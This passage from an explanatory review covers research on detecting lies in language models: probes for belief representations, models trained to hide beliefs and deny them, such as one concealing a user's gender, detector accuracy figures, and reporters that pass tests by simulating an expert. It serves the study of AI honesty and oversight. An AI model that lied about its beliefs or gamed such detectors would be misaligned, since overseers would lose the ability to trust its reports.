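A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and no single standard is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to 40–60% once they added negated statements. Coherence alone fails, as contrast-consistent search does, because a representation of "most Westerners believe this" can be almost as coherent as one of "this is true".

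Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and observing what the model does. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation to choose its advice.

On this view, a representation that tracks the truth and guides behaviour may be enough of a belief for a reporter to report. The vault's owner doesn't have to decide whether the predictor has a mind. If the predictor relies on an internal record of the diamond's position to forecast what a guard will find the next morning, an honest reporter can report that record.

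The standard of use may also help separate the truth from the judge's opinion. A predictor would use the diamond's position to forecast whether the pedestal is empty, and the judge's opinion to forecast what the judge will say. These uses are hard to tell apart in practice. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that there is no comprehensive test for use, because nobody fully understands how a language model produces its answers. A deceptive model also performs better with true beliefs, so good performance doesn't show how the model uses them.

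### Models built to lie

Most tests of lie detectors use models that researchers have instructed or trained to lie, but these models may not be lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green may really represent the sky as green, or may produce the sentence as a reflex. They examined seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

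They therefore trained 13 models whose chain of thought shows the hidden belief. One model treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form, *je suis allée*. On new tasks of this kind, the models built on the newer of two base models acted on the hidden belief 78% of the time.

Three detectors did much worse on these models than on models told to lie. The figures are median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels honest. Guessing gives 0.50.

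| Detector | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier that uses answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the problem was that a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated lies from honest answers in the trained models, although the first probe still ranked lies above honest answers about 75% of the time. Reporting only rankings can therefore make a detector look more useful than it would be in practice.

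A language model that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, but the test favoured this detector because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies where that text revealed the lying model's real belief. They describe any such test as circular, because researchers must detect a model's real belief to show that it is lying, and so can test detectors only on lies that some method can already expose.

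Their models also learned to lie by imitating a model that had followed written instructions. Lying that develops without anyone intending it may look different inside the network. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results suggest this, since detectors mostly missed the unprompted lies in their study. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses censored models, which nobody built for testing lie detectors. Asking the model to classify its own answer worked well there. This is encouraging, but a censored model may have no reason to hide that its answer was false, whereas a model that deceives for its own purposes would.

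### Questions nobody can check

Mallen and colleagues say they limited their experiments to questions that experts can answer because they would otherwise have no correct answers to score the probes against. Researchers therefore often use a judge who knows less than the model to supply the training labels, and an expert who knows more to mark the test.

A reporter can pass this test without being honest if it simulates the expert instead of the judge, because it then gets every disagreement case right. In the vault example, a reporter that simulated the patient observer, who checks for all hundred camera weaknesses, would score 100% on any test in which the operator used one of those weaknesses.

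Passing the test by imitating a judge is harder when the correct answers come from a record instead of anyone's judgement. The operator can choose a trick at random, or a computer can log every cell in the Game of Life, so that even an expert watching the footage would often be wrong. To pass, a reporter would have to use information that the expert could not infer from the footage. But people still have to design the scenes and write the questions, so the test covers only facts they know how to record and cannot include tampering that nobody has thought of.
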